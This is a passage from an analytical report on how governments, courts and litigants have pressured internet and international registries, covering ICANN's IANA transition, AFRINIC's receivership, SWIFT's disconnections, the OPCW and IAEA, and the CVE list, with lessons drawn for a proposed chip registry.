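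The announcement did not mention surveillance. It presented the move as the last step of the policy set out in the 1990s and said that ICANN had matured. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) acknowledged more openly that the US role had long irritated foreign governments and that calls for a UN takeover would grow louder if it continued. The disclosures probably determined the timing, since the policy was already sixteen years old and the contract could have run until 2019.

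Some UN officials misread the offer. According to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014), they welcomed it as a step towards the multilateral governance that the UN had been seeking, which NTIA had just ruled out.

### How the 2016 settlement worked

Drafting the plan took two years. One group, the ICG, worked out who would perform the IANA functions, and another worked on ICANN's accountability. The ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* records that the domain-name community made its part of the plan conditional on the accountability reforms. It did so because the Commerce Department was the only body that could discipline ICANN's board, and someone else would need that power once the department left.

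The new arrangement moved the IANA staff into a separate non-profit, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the domain-name work under a contract with ICANN. PTI depends on ICANN, which is its only member and controls most of the seats on its board. But because the IANA functions now sit in a unit with its own contract, somebody else could take them over without dismantling ICANN.

The power to discipline the board went to a new body called the Empowered Community. Its five members are the GAC and four groups that represent the regional address registries, country-code domains, generic domains and ordinary internet users. They can reject ICANN's budget or a change to its bylaws, and remove individual directors. Recalling the whole board requires four of the five to agree and no more than one to object. The Empowered Community is an association under California law so that it can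 go to court if the board ignores it.

The drafters had to give governments a role without giving them control. Government officials still cannot be voting directors. If no government has formally objected to the GAC's advice, the board must follow special procedures before rejecting it and now needs 60 percent of its votes to do so, instead of a simple majority. Any single government, including the United States, can therefore remove these protections by objecting. The GAC also cannot vote in the Empowered Community on disputes over how the board treated the GAC's own advice. The GAC had never reached a consensus against .xxx, so under these rules the board could have approved the domain by a simple majority.

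The settlement also fixed the weakness in independent review that the .xxx case had exposed. Under the new bylaws, a panel's decision binds ICANN, and the winner can ask a court to enforce it.

The last safeguard was the right to move the IANA functions to another operator. The engineers who write internet standards and the regional address registries have their own agreements with ICANN and can end them after giving notice. Moving the domain-name work is much harder. It requires a special review, then approval from the councils for country-code and generic domains, the ICANN board and the Empowered Community. ICANN also transferred the IANA trademark and the iana.org address to a trust that serves the standards engineers, so it could not keep the name if it lost the work. A chip registry could cheaply do the same by placing its name and a current copy of its database with a trustee in another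 country.

Almost none of this had been tried when the contract ended. ICANN and Verisign had tested a root-zone system that left out NTIA by running it in parallel with the real one for 90 days, and it worked. NTIA rejected calls for a similar trial of the Empowered Community's powers because they were a last resort that it hoped nobody would ever use. That is a fair reason not to test the power to recall the board, but it meant nobody knew whether five groups with different interests could act together against the board.

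### Congress and the four states

American critics, whose objections were the opposite of Russia's and China's, feared that authoritarian governments would capture ICANN without the contract. Republicans in Congress added a clause to spending laws to bar NTIA from using federal money to give up its role. The 2016 version applied only to the fiscal year ending 30 September 2016. NTIA extended the contract to that date and let it lapse at midnight. Senator Ted Cruz and several colleagues argued that NTIA had already broken the law by spending money on preparations, according to The Daily Signal's *Government Blesses ICANN Transition*.

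Cruz and three other Republicans also asked in September 2015 whether the root zone file was government property, which the Constitution lets only Congress give away. CircleID's *Congress Must Approve Transfer of IANA Function to ICANN* (2015) warned that an American judge might one day take the internet back if Congress had not consented. Lawyers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, answered on 12 September 2016 in *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) that the file and the domain name system were unlikely to be government property. The government owned a contractual right to have the work done, but it would dispose of that right only if it ended the agreements early, and NTIA had the authority to do that as well.

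Cruz's bill to require an act of Congress for the transfer never passed, and his allies failed to add a ban on it to the end-of-September spending law. On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in federal court in Galveston, Texas. They argued that NTIA was giving away public property, and that an unsupervised ICANN could censor speech or interfere with the .gov addresses that states use. Judge George Hanks heard the case on 30 September, hours before the contract expired. He refused to stop the transfer, finding that predictions of what ICANN might do were not enough to justify an emergency order.

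### What the United States kept

ICANN and PTI are both Californian corporations, so American courts can give them orders, and US competition law and sanctions apply to them. ICANN may need a licence from the Treasury before it can do business with a company in a sanctioned country. People with court judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks had already tried to seize Iran's domain, .ir. In August 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let them, because a seizure would have hurt too many people who had nothing to do with the case. The US government had taken ICANN's side. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that .ir could be seized, but did not decide whether American law allowed it.

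The Commerce Department also kept part of its agreement with Verisign. Verisign's root-zone duties moved to a new contract with ICANN, but the department still had a say in the price of .com names, which numbered more than 100 million. US government bodies, including NASA, still ran three of the thirteen root servers.

People who call the transfer nominal rely on this list. The ICG (2015) replied that people from all over the world would shape the two corporations' policies, even though both would stay under Californian jurisdiction. That is true, but the accountability design depends on American courts, where the Empowered Community and the winners of independent reviews would go to enforce their rights. NTIA's description of its own role as clerical also supports the sceptics, because if the work was only clerical, the United States gave up very little.

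The .xxx case is the best evidence that the transfer was real. In 2005 a polite letter from a mid-ranking US official could delay a domain because his agency approved root-zone changes and awarded ICANN's contract. After 1 October 2016 the same letter would have had no more legal force than one from Brazil. Foreign governments could also no longer ask Washington to block a domain for them, as Kroes had done. The United States had lost the ability to apply pressure quietly and deny it afterwards, which was the only kind of pressure that had worked on .xxx. To compel ICANN, it would now have to win a lawsuit, impose sanctions or pass a law, and ICANN could contest any of these in public.

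## 2016 to 2026: internet registries under pressure without a US contract

After the IANA contract lapsed, ICANN and the regional registries that hand out internet addresses faced governments and courts without US backing or oversight. They refused a foreign government that had no jurisdiction over them but gave way to the authorities of the places where they were incorporated. The worst damage came from a private company, which used the courts of Mauritius to leave Africa's address registry without a working board for about three years.

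### Ukraine asks for Russia's domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent and the Soviet-era .su. He also asked for help revoking the security certificates of websites under those domains, and for the shutdown of root-server copies in Moscow and St Petersburg. He separately asked RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

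Ukraine had a seat on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee and much public sympathy, but no legal power to compel anyone. ICANN and RIPE NCC both refused its requests. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, replied on 2 March that ICANN's policies did not let it remove a country's domain at another country's request, that it had no control over certificates, and that independent operators ran the root servers. He added that ICANN had no mandate to punish anybody and that Russians needed internet access to get reliable information.

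A few dozen engineers, researchers and politicians, including Bill Woodcock of the non-profit Packet Clearing House, answered in an open letter on 10 March. They agreed that removing .ru would mainly hurt ordinary people, but thought the internet's institutions should be able to impose narrower sanctions. They proposed a small multistakeholder body that would publish lists of military and propaganda addresses, which each network could decide whether to block. The new body would have the record and rule roles, and the networks would keep the gate role.

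Marby's refusal was consistent with ICANN's rules, but Ukraine's request was not a hard test of ICANN's independence. Ukraine could not sue ICANN in California or cut its budget, Washington did not order ICANN to comply, and the Commerce Department no longer controlled the root.

### California and the sale of .org

Two years earlier, ICANN had faced an official who did have power over it. In November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities and campaign groups, which use many of the roughly ten million .org names, feared higher prices and weaker protection against censorship. ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices a few months before. The registry's contract with ICANN required ICANN's consent to a change of control.

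As California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra supervised the state's charitable corporations, including ICANN. He demanded documents from ICANN in January 2020. On 15 April, shortly before its board was due to decide, he urged it to reject the sale of the .org registry and warned that his office might act if it did not. The board refused consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with an owner that had to serve investors, and to the $360 million of debt that the registry would take on. The Internet Society kept .org. Its chief executive, Andrew Sullivan, complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which he said it was never meant to be.

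Becerra's letter may not have decided the matter, since the board had also heard months of protest from .org's users and had its own doubts about the debt. But he could have taken ICANN to court, which no foreign official could have done. The 2016 settlement had not changed the state's supervision of charities.

### RIPE NCC and European sanctions

RIPE NCC is a Dutch association based in Amsterdam, with members in the European Union, Russia, Iran and Syria. EU sanctions forbid anyone in the Union to supply money or "economic resources" to the people and companies they list. RIPE NCC asked the Dutch foreign ministry whether internet addresses counted as economic resources, and the ministry said they did.

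RIPE NCC therefore freezes a listed member's registrations. The member keeps its existing addresses but cannot transfer them or obtain more. RIPE NCC argued that it should be exempt because sanctions should not disturb the record of who uses which address, but it did not claim a right to disregard the law. It publishes regular reports on the members affected. SWIFT, the bank-messaging company in Belgium, has to follow the same EU rules.

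The organisation that rejected Ukraine's request in 2022 applied the European Union's lists because it was subject to EU jurisdiction, not Ukraine's. A freeze on addresses is fairly mild because the existing ones continue to work. If a chip registry in Amsterdam had to freeze a company's entries, the company could not register new chips. That would hurt far more if manufacturers serviced only registered chips.

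### How AFRINIC lost its board

AFRINIC, the internet address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, is a company in Mauritius with more than 2,000 members. It records who holds which addresses and hands out new ones. It is probably the internet body most like a chip registry, because it keeps a list of scarce, valuable things that companies want to trade.

Between 2013 and 2016 AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company run by Lu Heng. At the market price of about $50 each given in CircleID's *Afrinic faces receivership amidst legal battles* (2023), they would be worth more than $300 million. In March 2021 AFRINIC told the company that it had broken its registration agreement, and moved to take the addresses back. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) traces the conflict to a disagreement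 about using African addresses in other regions.

There was also a deeper disagreement about ownership. AFRINIC treats addresses as a common resource for networks in its region that need them. According to *ICANN's Open Letter to the Mauritius Minister of Information Technology* (Lindqvist, 2025), the Number Resource Society, a group with ties to Lu, wants holders to own them outright. Kurt Erik Lindqvist is ICANN's chief executive, and ICANN's authority over addresses rests on the view that they are not property.

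Cloud Innovation brought more than half of the almost one hundred proceedings that AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists between June 2020 and June 2026. It lost many of them, including an attempt to seize AFRINIC's 6.9 million unused addresses, which judges rejected within four days. AFRINIC also won the first dispute over the company's membership, both at trial and on appeal.

A few court victories were enough to seriously harm AFRINIC. In July 2021 Cloud Innovation obtained a provisional freeze on AFRINIC's accounts at two banks. The freeze covered up to $50 million, according to Techweez's *Afrinet internet registry placed under receivership* (2023). A judge ended it on 15 October, after about twelve weeks. In December another judge granted an injunction that, according to Cloud Innovation, stopped AFRINIC from ending the company's membership or reclaiming the addresses. Cloud Innovation was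 also seeking $1.8 billion in compensation and $80 million for defamation.

AFRINIC's own bylaws then weakened it further, because they required at least five directors for a valid board meeting. The Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd* (2024) sets out what followed. AFRINIC held its last annual meeting in June 2022 and lost its chief executive that November. In March 2023, Cloud Innovation asked for a receiver, an official who runs a company under a court's supervision. By September, AFRINIC had at most four directors.

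AFRINIC sent lawyers to oppose the request, but the judge excluded them on 11 September 2023. She held that they could not rely on the 2021 board resolution under which they were hired, because AFRINIC no longer had a working board or a chief executive to instruct them. The next day she refused to let a manager speak for the staff because no board had authorised him. She then appointed the Official Receiver, a civil servant, to preserve the company and organise an election within six months, and forbade AFRINIC to relocate, merge or accept a takeover.

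Benjamin Eshun, one of the last directors, appealed on 28 September 2023, and Cloud Innovation argued that his appeal automatically displaced the receiver. On 15 October 2024, the appeal judges ruled that Eshun's term had expired ten days before he filed and that one director could not have acted for the board. They restored the receivership and gave the receiver two months to hold the election, which they called "a matter of utmost urgency", but it was not held until eleven months after the ruling.

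None of these rulings was obviously unreasonable as company law, and the first judge was trying to get AFRINIC a new board. Together, though, they left AFRINIC unable to defend itself without a board, and unable to elect a board while the argument over its defence continued. A chip registry could reduce this risk with bylaws that let the remaining directors fill vacancies and instruct lawyers. The ban on relocation would be harder to guard against, because a registry that plans to escape pressure by moving abroad has to move before anyone sues it, or a local judge may order it to stay.

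### The annulled election

Cloud Innovation applied in February 2025 to replace the receiver, and the court appointed Gowtamsingh Dabee, an accountant. His first attempt at an election went badly. Nobody from AFRINIC's region sat on the committee that vetted candidates. In late April, AFRINIC's members discovered that the Mauritian companies register listed Cloud Innovation as a "registered member", a category that AFRINIC's bylaws associate with directors. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil* (2025), a judge blamed the Registrar of Companies for the error and cleared AFRINIC and Dabee. In his CircleID article, *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, Lu himself accepts that the category was wrong.

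ICANN went to court before the vote, and the judge ordered Dabee to counter the impression that one member had too much influence. Members voted in person on 23 June. AFRINIC's bylaws let a member carry proxies for no more than five others, but the election's rules set no such limit on powers of attorney. Some members told ICANN that when they arrived to vote, they learned that somebody else held a power of attorney in their name that they had never granted.

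The nomination committee suspended the election that evening. ISPA, a South African providers' association, had objected to the election. Its *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025) reports that Dabee announced on 25 June that counting had continued, then annulled the vote that same evening after protests from ISPA, ICANN and the Mauritian government. The Supreme Court gave him until 30 September to hold a new election.

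It is still unclear how much fraud there was. Dabee found one forged power of attorney, while ICANN had received complaints from several members. The news site Blue Tech Wave insisted there had been only one forgery, but Lindqvist reports that Cloud Innovation's chief executive funds the site, which published more than 50 articles about AFRINIC in two weeks. ICANN is not neutral either, because it was suing over the election. It published its own letters to Dabee but not his replies, which he had asked it to keep private.

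### ICANN and the prime minister step in

On 25 June ICANN warned Dabee that it might formally review whether AFRINIC still met the conditions for being an address registry. It repeated the warning on 3 and 16 July. ICANN had recognised AFRINIC in 2005 under a 2001 policy mainly about setting up new registries. It had adopted procedures for checking existing ones only in December 2024. ICANN could threaten AFRINIC's recognition, but it could not appoint directors or move the registry's work elsewhere on its own.

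Lindqvist also asked whether AFRINIC had working backups of its records. Three weeks later he still had no confirmation. He proposed that all five regional registries regularly deposit a copy of their data with an outside custodian, as companies that sell domain names already do. Until AFRINIC did that, ICANN's threat to withdraw recognition was weak, because withdrawal would be dangerous if a successor had no reliable copy of the records.

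Cloud Innovation had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court on 9 July to wind up AFRINIC, arguing that a supervised handover was the best way to protect the networks that depended on the registry. ICANN called the request an attempt by one member to gain control for commercial reasons.

On 18 July the prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, made AFRINIC a "declared company", which allows the state to investigate its affairs. In his notice, reproduced in the mailing-list post *AfriNIC*, he complained of "serious reputational damage to Mauritius as a jurisdiction internationally". The newspaper L'Express reported that the inspector was to be a sitting Supreme Court judge, because the case involved complex law and possible misuse of the courts. Dabee (2025) welcomed the inquiry and promised to cooperate.

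In August Cloud Innovation obtained an interim order against the inspection and asked for judicial review of the prime minister's decision. A judge had stopped the government within weeks, even though it was acting under its own statute and had clear authority over a company on its own territory.

That outcome complicates the advice to put a registry in a country whose courts restrain the government. Courts in Mauritius protected a private litigant from the prime minister, and they would presumably have protected AFRINIC if he had tried to seize it. But they had also frozen AFRINIC's accounts and heard dozens of claims against it. A body that runs a registry in such a country also needs protection from its own members, such as an agreement to take disputes to arbitration first, and it needs enough money in reserve to survive a freeze.

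AFRINIC's paralysis mostly affected users who needed new allocations, which it had stopped making. Networks that already had addresses could keep using them. Dabee resumed allocations on 1 July 2025 as an exception, to clear a backlog.

### AFRINIC in late 2026

Dabee banned proxies and powers of attorney for the second election. Each member had to name its voter, and AFRINIC published the names. Cloud Innovation sought an order to stop the vote but failed to get one. AFRINIC's *Board Announcement* (2025) dates the election to 12 September. On 8 October Dabee applied to end the receivership.

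The receiver's application was still pending in June 2026, and he was still in office in November, so AFRINIC has had both an elected board and a receiver for more than a year. It has resumed some ordinary work and called a meeting in Cape Town on 18 November 2026 to discuss six draft policies, according to an AFRINIC press release (2026).

The litigation continues. On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court let ICANN join the winding-up case as a party. It also issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation over a publication claiming that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses, according to AFRINIC (2026). In CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* (2026), Emmanuel Vitus, a consultant critical of Cloud Innovation, writes that the court has reinstated the winding-up petition and is expected to hear it in February 2027. He cites an unnamed judge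 and other sources in Mauritius, but found no published order setting the date.

A second dispute concerns Cloud Innovation's legal status. In October 2026 the Registrar of Companies again entered it as a member of AFRINIC. On 29 October Dabee demanded that she delete the entry, and sent copies of his demand to the prime minister and other officials. Nkosi (2026) describes both sides' positions in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 requiring AFRINIC to record it as a member. AFRINIC relies on an oral ruling eight days later that called the company "simply a resource member", a status that AFRINIC says does not carry the same rights.

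The answer matters because members in the company-law sense can vote on directors. Lu also makes a reasonable point about consistency, since the court accepted his company's right to seek a receiver in 2023 and the present board came out of that receivership. But that does not mean his company should have rights that the other 2,000 members lack. The dispute was unresolved when Williams (2026) reported on it on 6 December in *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*, relying largely on Cloud Innovation's statements.

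The other address registries are now writing the rules that were missing in 2021. Their joint body, the Number Resource Organization (NRO), published *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025), which drafts rules for recognising, running and derecognising a regional registry. A proposal to derecognise a registry would need the support of a quarter of that registry's members. In *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026), the NRO defends that threshold as deliberately high and adds that a proposal with less support could still give ICANN or the other registries grounds to act.

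The threshold would stop a single company from removing a registry, however many addresses the company held. It could also be hard to reach if a registry's members are scattered over a continent and seldom vote. According to ASO AC's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Update* (2026), the drafters planned to finish by the end of 2026 and then seek approval from the registries and ICANN. AFRINIC may therefore return to court before the new rules apply.

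### The United Nations review

While AFRINIC's receiver waited for his discharge, governments resumed the debate they had left unresolved in Tunis in 2005. On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The Assembly reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, so the UN no longer has to renew the forum's mandate.

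Rosas's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025) called this a significant victory on behalf of the Internet Society, which had campaigned for it. A permanent forum can plan its finances and programme further ahead. But law professor Joanna Kulesza argues in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) that "permanence has not translated into authority". In her view, governments now make the important decisions through security policy, trade agreements and criminal law, including a UN cybercrime convention whose data-access rules apply to the companies that run registries.

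Kulesza is right about the forum's powers, but ICANN did not need the review to give the forum any. ICANN mainly wanted to prevent governments from creating the intergovernmental council that several of them had sought in 2005, and they did not create one. Most of the successful pressure since 2016 has come through court orders and sanctions lists, and the review offers no help against either.

### A council for the root servers

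The root servers have largely escaped that kind of pressure, partly because nobody is in charge of them. Twelve organisations run them, with no agreed way to remove a failing operator or choose a replacement. A working group of operators and ICANN participants adopted a solution by consensus on 18 February 2026, after six years of work.

The planned council would have 24 votes. The twelve operators would have one vote each, the organisations that run generic domains would share six, and those that run country domains would share another six. The standards engineers, the IANA staff and Verisign, in its role as editor of the root zone, would attend without a vote. ICANN would pay most of the council's costs during the first two of three phases.

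The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee of senior engineers that oversees the development of internet standards, sent ICANN serious objections on 15 October. The German trade newsletter Domain Brief reports in *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* that the IAB thinks the council could not hold the operators to account, yet would promise them funding and practically guarantee their survival. The voting rules support this complaint, because the operators would have half the votes and could block any decision that needed a majority, including one to remove an operator.

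The IAB wants six changes before anyone sets up the council:

- Ordinary internet users, governments, the address registries and the standards engineers should get seats.
- The operators, the domain registries and these other groups should carry equal weight.
- No organisation should vote twice. Verisign, for example, runs two root servers and .com.
- An independent panel should hear appeals over the appointment, suspension or removal of operators.
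- The wider community should have the same kind of control over the council that it has over ICANN's board.
- The funding should be settled in advance.

ICANN's board planned to discuss the model in October but had not announced a decision. The IAB's version would make the operators more accountable but somewhat less independent. A government that wanted to remove a foreign operator would now have nobody to ask. Governments could pressure a council that had the power to remove operators, and under the IAB's proposal they would have some of the votes. The operators' proposal avoids much of that risk by making removal very difficult, even when an operator deserves it.

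## 2001 to 2026: what happened to SWIFT, two treaty inspectorates and the CVE list

ICANN and the address registries keep mostly public records about networks. A chip registry would also hold commercial secrets and have to count physical goods that their owners might want to hide. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries messages between banks, has long held similarly confidential data. Inspectors from two treaty organisations, the OPCW and the IAEA, count chemicals and nuclear material. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, much as a registry would number chips.

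### SWIFT and the Treasury's subpoenas

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks, which move the money themselves. When a bank in Milan pays a bank in Osaka, a SWIFT message usually gives the names, accounts and amount. SWIFT says it connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, and its roughly 2,400 shareholders, all financial institutions, elect a board of 25. The central banks of the G10 countries oversee it, led by the National Bank of Belgium.

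Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began subpoenaing SWIFT's messages. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT stored all relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). A subpoena served in the United States could therefore cover messages about a payment between two European banks.

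SWIFT complied because it had offices and data on American soil, but it bargained over the terms. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, told the European Parliament that the Treasury could search the data only for a specific terrorism investigation, that SWIFT's staff monitored the process in real time, and that an outside audit firm checked it (SWIFT, 2009). These were unusually good terms for a company under subpoena. SWIFT's members and their customers knew nothing about the programme until *The New York Times* revealed it in June 2006. After a long investigation, Belgium's data protection commission concluded in December 2008 that SWIFT had been obliged to comply.

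SWIFT then began storing its data in separate American and European zones. From 1 January 2010, messages between European banks stayed in Europe, beyond the reach of a US subpoena. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement to supply the data but accepted a revised one. Since 1 August 2010, SWIFT has also had to answer binding requests for messages held in Europe, as it explains in *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*.

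European police forces came to rely on the programme, which gave governments that might have defended SWIFT's confidentiality a reason not to. Police and other EU authorities made 15 requests for searches in the programme's first six months under the agreement, and 508 in the three years to November 2021. The European Commission reports that by then almost half of all the leads went to Europol, the EU's police agency.

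The Treasury could demand SWIFT's data because some of SWIFT's servers were in the United States and subject to US law. SWIFT kept control of its network and won real limits on the Treasury's searches, but it could no longer promise its members that only they would see their messages. The same problem affects one of the cheap safeguards for a chip registry, which is to keep a spare copy of the database with a trustee abroad. The copy protects the registry against seizure at home, but it also exposes the data to a second government unless the trustee holds it encrypted and doesn't have the key.

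### Who made SWIFT cut off Iran and Russia

SWIFT says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and only follows EU law, which binds it as a Belgian company. EU law required most of its disconnections, but not all of them.

In March 2012 the EU prohibited messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them two days after announcing the order. "This EU decision forces Swift to take action," Campos said in the announcement by SWIFT (2012). American senators had been threatening sanctions on SWIFT itself since the start of the year. In *SWIFT Sanctions*, Dubowitz (2018) argues that this threat caused the disconnection and that SWIFT wanted the EU order as political cover. Dubowitz ran a Washington group that favoured the cut-off, and his memo credits a statute that became law only in August 2012, five months after the disconnection. The Senate committee's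 earlier vote may well have sped up the EU's decision. But the EU had its own dispute with Iran over its nuclear programme and had agreed an oil embargo in January, so nobody can say how much American pressure contributed to the decision.

November 2018 is a much cleaner test, because European law conflicted with the US demand. President Trump had left the nuclear deal with Iran in May, and the Treasury gave SWIFT until 4 November to cut off the Iranian banks that the US was putting back under sanctions. The EU wanted to save the deal. According to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018), it had used its blocking statute, a law against complying with certain foreign sanctions, to try to stop SWIFT from obeying.

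On 5 November SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks anyway. It called the step regrettable and gave the stability of the global financial system as its only reason. If SWIFT had said it was obeying the Treasury, it would have come close to admitting a breach of EU law.

The American threat worked on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, because Washington could target the banks and officials who ran it. As Dubowitz points out, the 2012 statute lets the president sanction the banks represented on SWIFT's board, or SWIFT's officials personally, and leave the network running. A large international bank cannot do without dollars, and dollar payments generally pass through banks under US jurisdiction. Washington was using its control of one chokepoint, dollar payments, to pressure the body that controlled another, an indirect form of weaponized interdependence. A chip registry with directors from Nvidia,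 Google and Samsung would be exposed to the same pressure wherever it had its office.

SWIFT disconnected the last North Korean banks in March 2017, when the EU had no sanctions against them. A European Commission spokesperson called the disconnection a commercial matter for SWIFT. SWIFT nevertheless now describes the 2018 suspension as an isolated event.

Russia's case was legally simple. EU regulations of March and June 2022 barred SWIFT from serving certain Russian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them, along with banks in Belarus. In 2025 the EU listed more banks and banned any transaction with those on the list. The United States supported these measures but did not need to threaten anyone. Russia's central bank belonged to a forum in which SWIFT's overseers share information with other central banks, but membership gave it no way to stop the disconnections.

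Countries that feared disconnection had started building substitutes years before. In September 2014 the European Parliament passed a resolution urging governments to consider removing Russia from SWIFT, and Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. China opened CIPS, which clears and settles payments in yuan, in 2015. SPFS has let Russian banks keep messaging one another domestically, but it has far fewer users abroad, and in June 2024 the EU banned European firms operating outside Russia from connecting to it. CIPS has grown faster, although many banks that use it still send their instructions over SWIFT.

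France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 so that European firms could trade with Iran without dollars. It completed only one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. Even with a new payment channel, few European companies wanted to risk their American business for Iranian customers.

SWIFT has kept nearly all its users through five rounds of disconnections, but it has lost its claim to neutrality, at least with governments that expect to be sanctioned next. Those governments have been leaving slowly because most other banks still use SWIFT.

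### The OPCW loses its director-general

Immunity from local courts did not protect the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a treaty organisation in The Hague. The OPCW sends inspectors to watch states destroy their chemical weapons and to visit chemical plants. In 2000 its members unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a term that was to end in May 2005.

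Early in 2002 the United States set out to remove Bustani as head of the OPCW. American officials, led by John Bolton at the State Department, accused him of mismanaging the organisation's money, behaving confrontationally and seeking inappropriate roles for it. Bustani said the reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors while Washington was building a case for war. The budget troubles were real, though the United States had contributed to them by paying late, and both motives could have been at work.

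The United States first tried to remove Bustani in March 2002, with a motion of no confidence in the 41-member executive council. It won 17 votes, well short of the two-thirds it needed, with 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then had a special session of all the member states called, and on 22 April they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so a third of the organisation's 145 members were enough to remove its head. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, which gave the other members a good reason to abstain.

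Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In Judgment 2232, of 16 July 2003, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that an international organisation cannot work properly unless its officials are independent, and that they are not independent if member states can dismiss the head at will. A dismissal during a fixed term would require serious misconduct and a chance to answer the accusation before an impartial body. There had been no finding of serious misconduct against Bustani, and he had not been given such a hearing.

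The tribunal awarded him pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros for moral damage, but did not reinstate him. His successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had already been in office for a year. The OPCW kept its treaty, its inspectors and its American funding. Its later heads knew that a determined large contributor could remove them in a few months, and that a court would rule against the removal only after it had happened.

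The pressure came mainly through the removal of leaders, and secondarily through money. A registry's founders could make removal harder by requiring a majority of all members, counting abstainers in the total, which would have kept Bustani in office. They could also delay any dismissal until a tribunal has heard the case.

### The IAEA and Iran's consent

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it depends on their consent at several stages. A state first joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. It then declares its nuclear material and sites, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they measure, photograph and seal. The state can reject individual inspectors. Wider access, including to undeclared locations, comes mainly from an additional protocol that each state can choose whether to sign.

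If a state refuses access it has promised, inspectors cannot force their way in. The agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. The state is still legally required to allow access in the meantime, but that requirement gives the agency no information.

Iran had been withdrawing its consent in stages. It stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021 and removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022. On 12 June 2025 the board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying the pretext for the attacks. Parliament voted to suspend cooperation, President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force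 on 2 July, and the inspectors left the country within days. Any new inspection would need approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

Some inspectors returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran and the agency agreed on a procedure for resuming other inspections. Later that month the UN's old sanctions on Iran came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran said the Cairo agreement no longer held. Iran formally ended the agreement in November, after the agency's board demanded that it account for its uranium.

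By then inspectors had visited several undamaged sites but none of the bombed enrichment plants. The agency began 2026 unable to confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. It had last accounted for that stock in June 2025.

Iran used none of the five levers that governments have applied to ICANN and the other holders. It had no control over the IAEA's budget, leadership or legal seat, and did not need any, because it controlled inspectors' access to its nuclear sites. The IAEA kept its mandate and its access to almost every other country, but it could no longer monitor the material its members most wanted it to watch.

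SWIFT does not have this weakness, because banks notify it of payments in the course of making them. A chip registry that relied on visits to data centres would have the same weakness as the IAEA, and its entries would go out of date faster, because chips are easier to move than enrichment plants. The entries would stay more current if owners had to update them to get something they wanted, such as repairs.

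### The CVE list nearly runs out of money

Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given each publicly disclosed software flaw a number and a short record, so that security teams can tell when they are talking about the same flaw. Several hundred "numbering authorities", most of them software companies, issue the numbers under common rules. MITRE runs the system, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. The list only records flaws and doesn't oblige anyone to fix them, but security software worldwide relies on its numbers.

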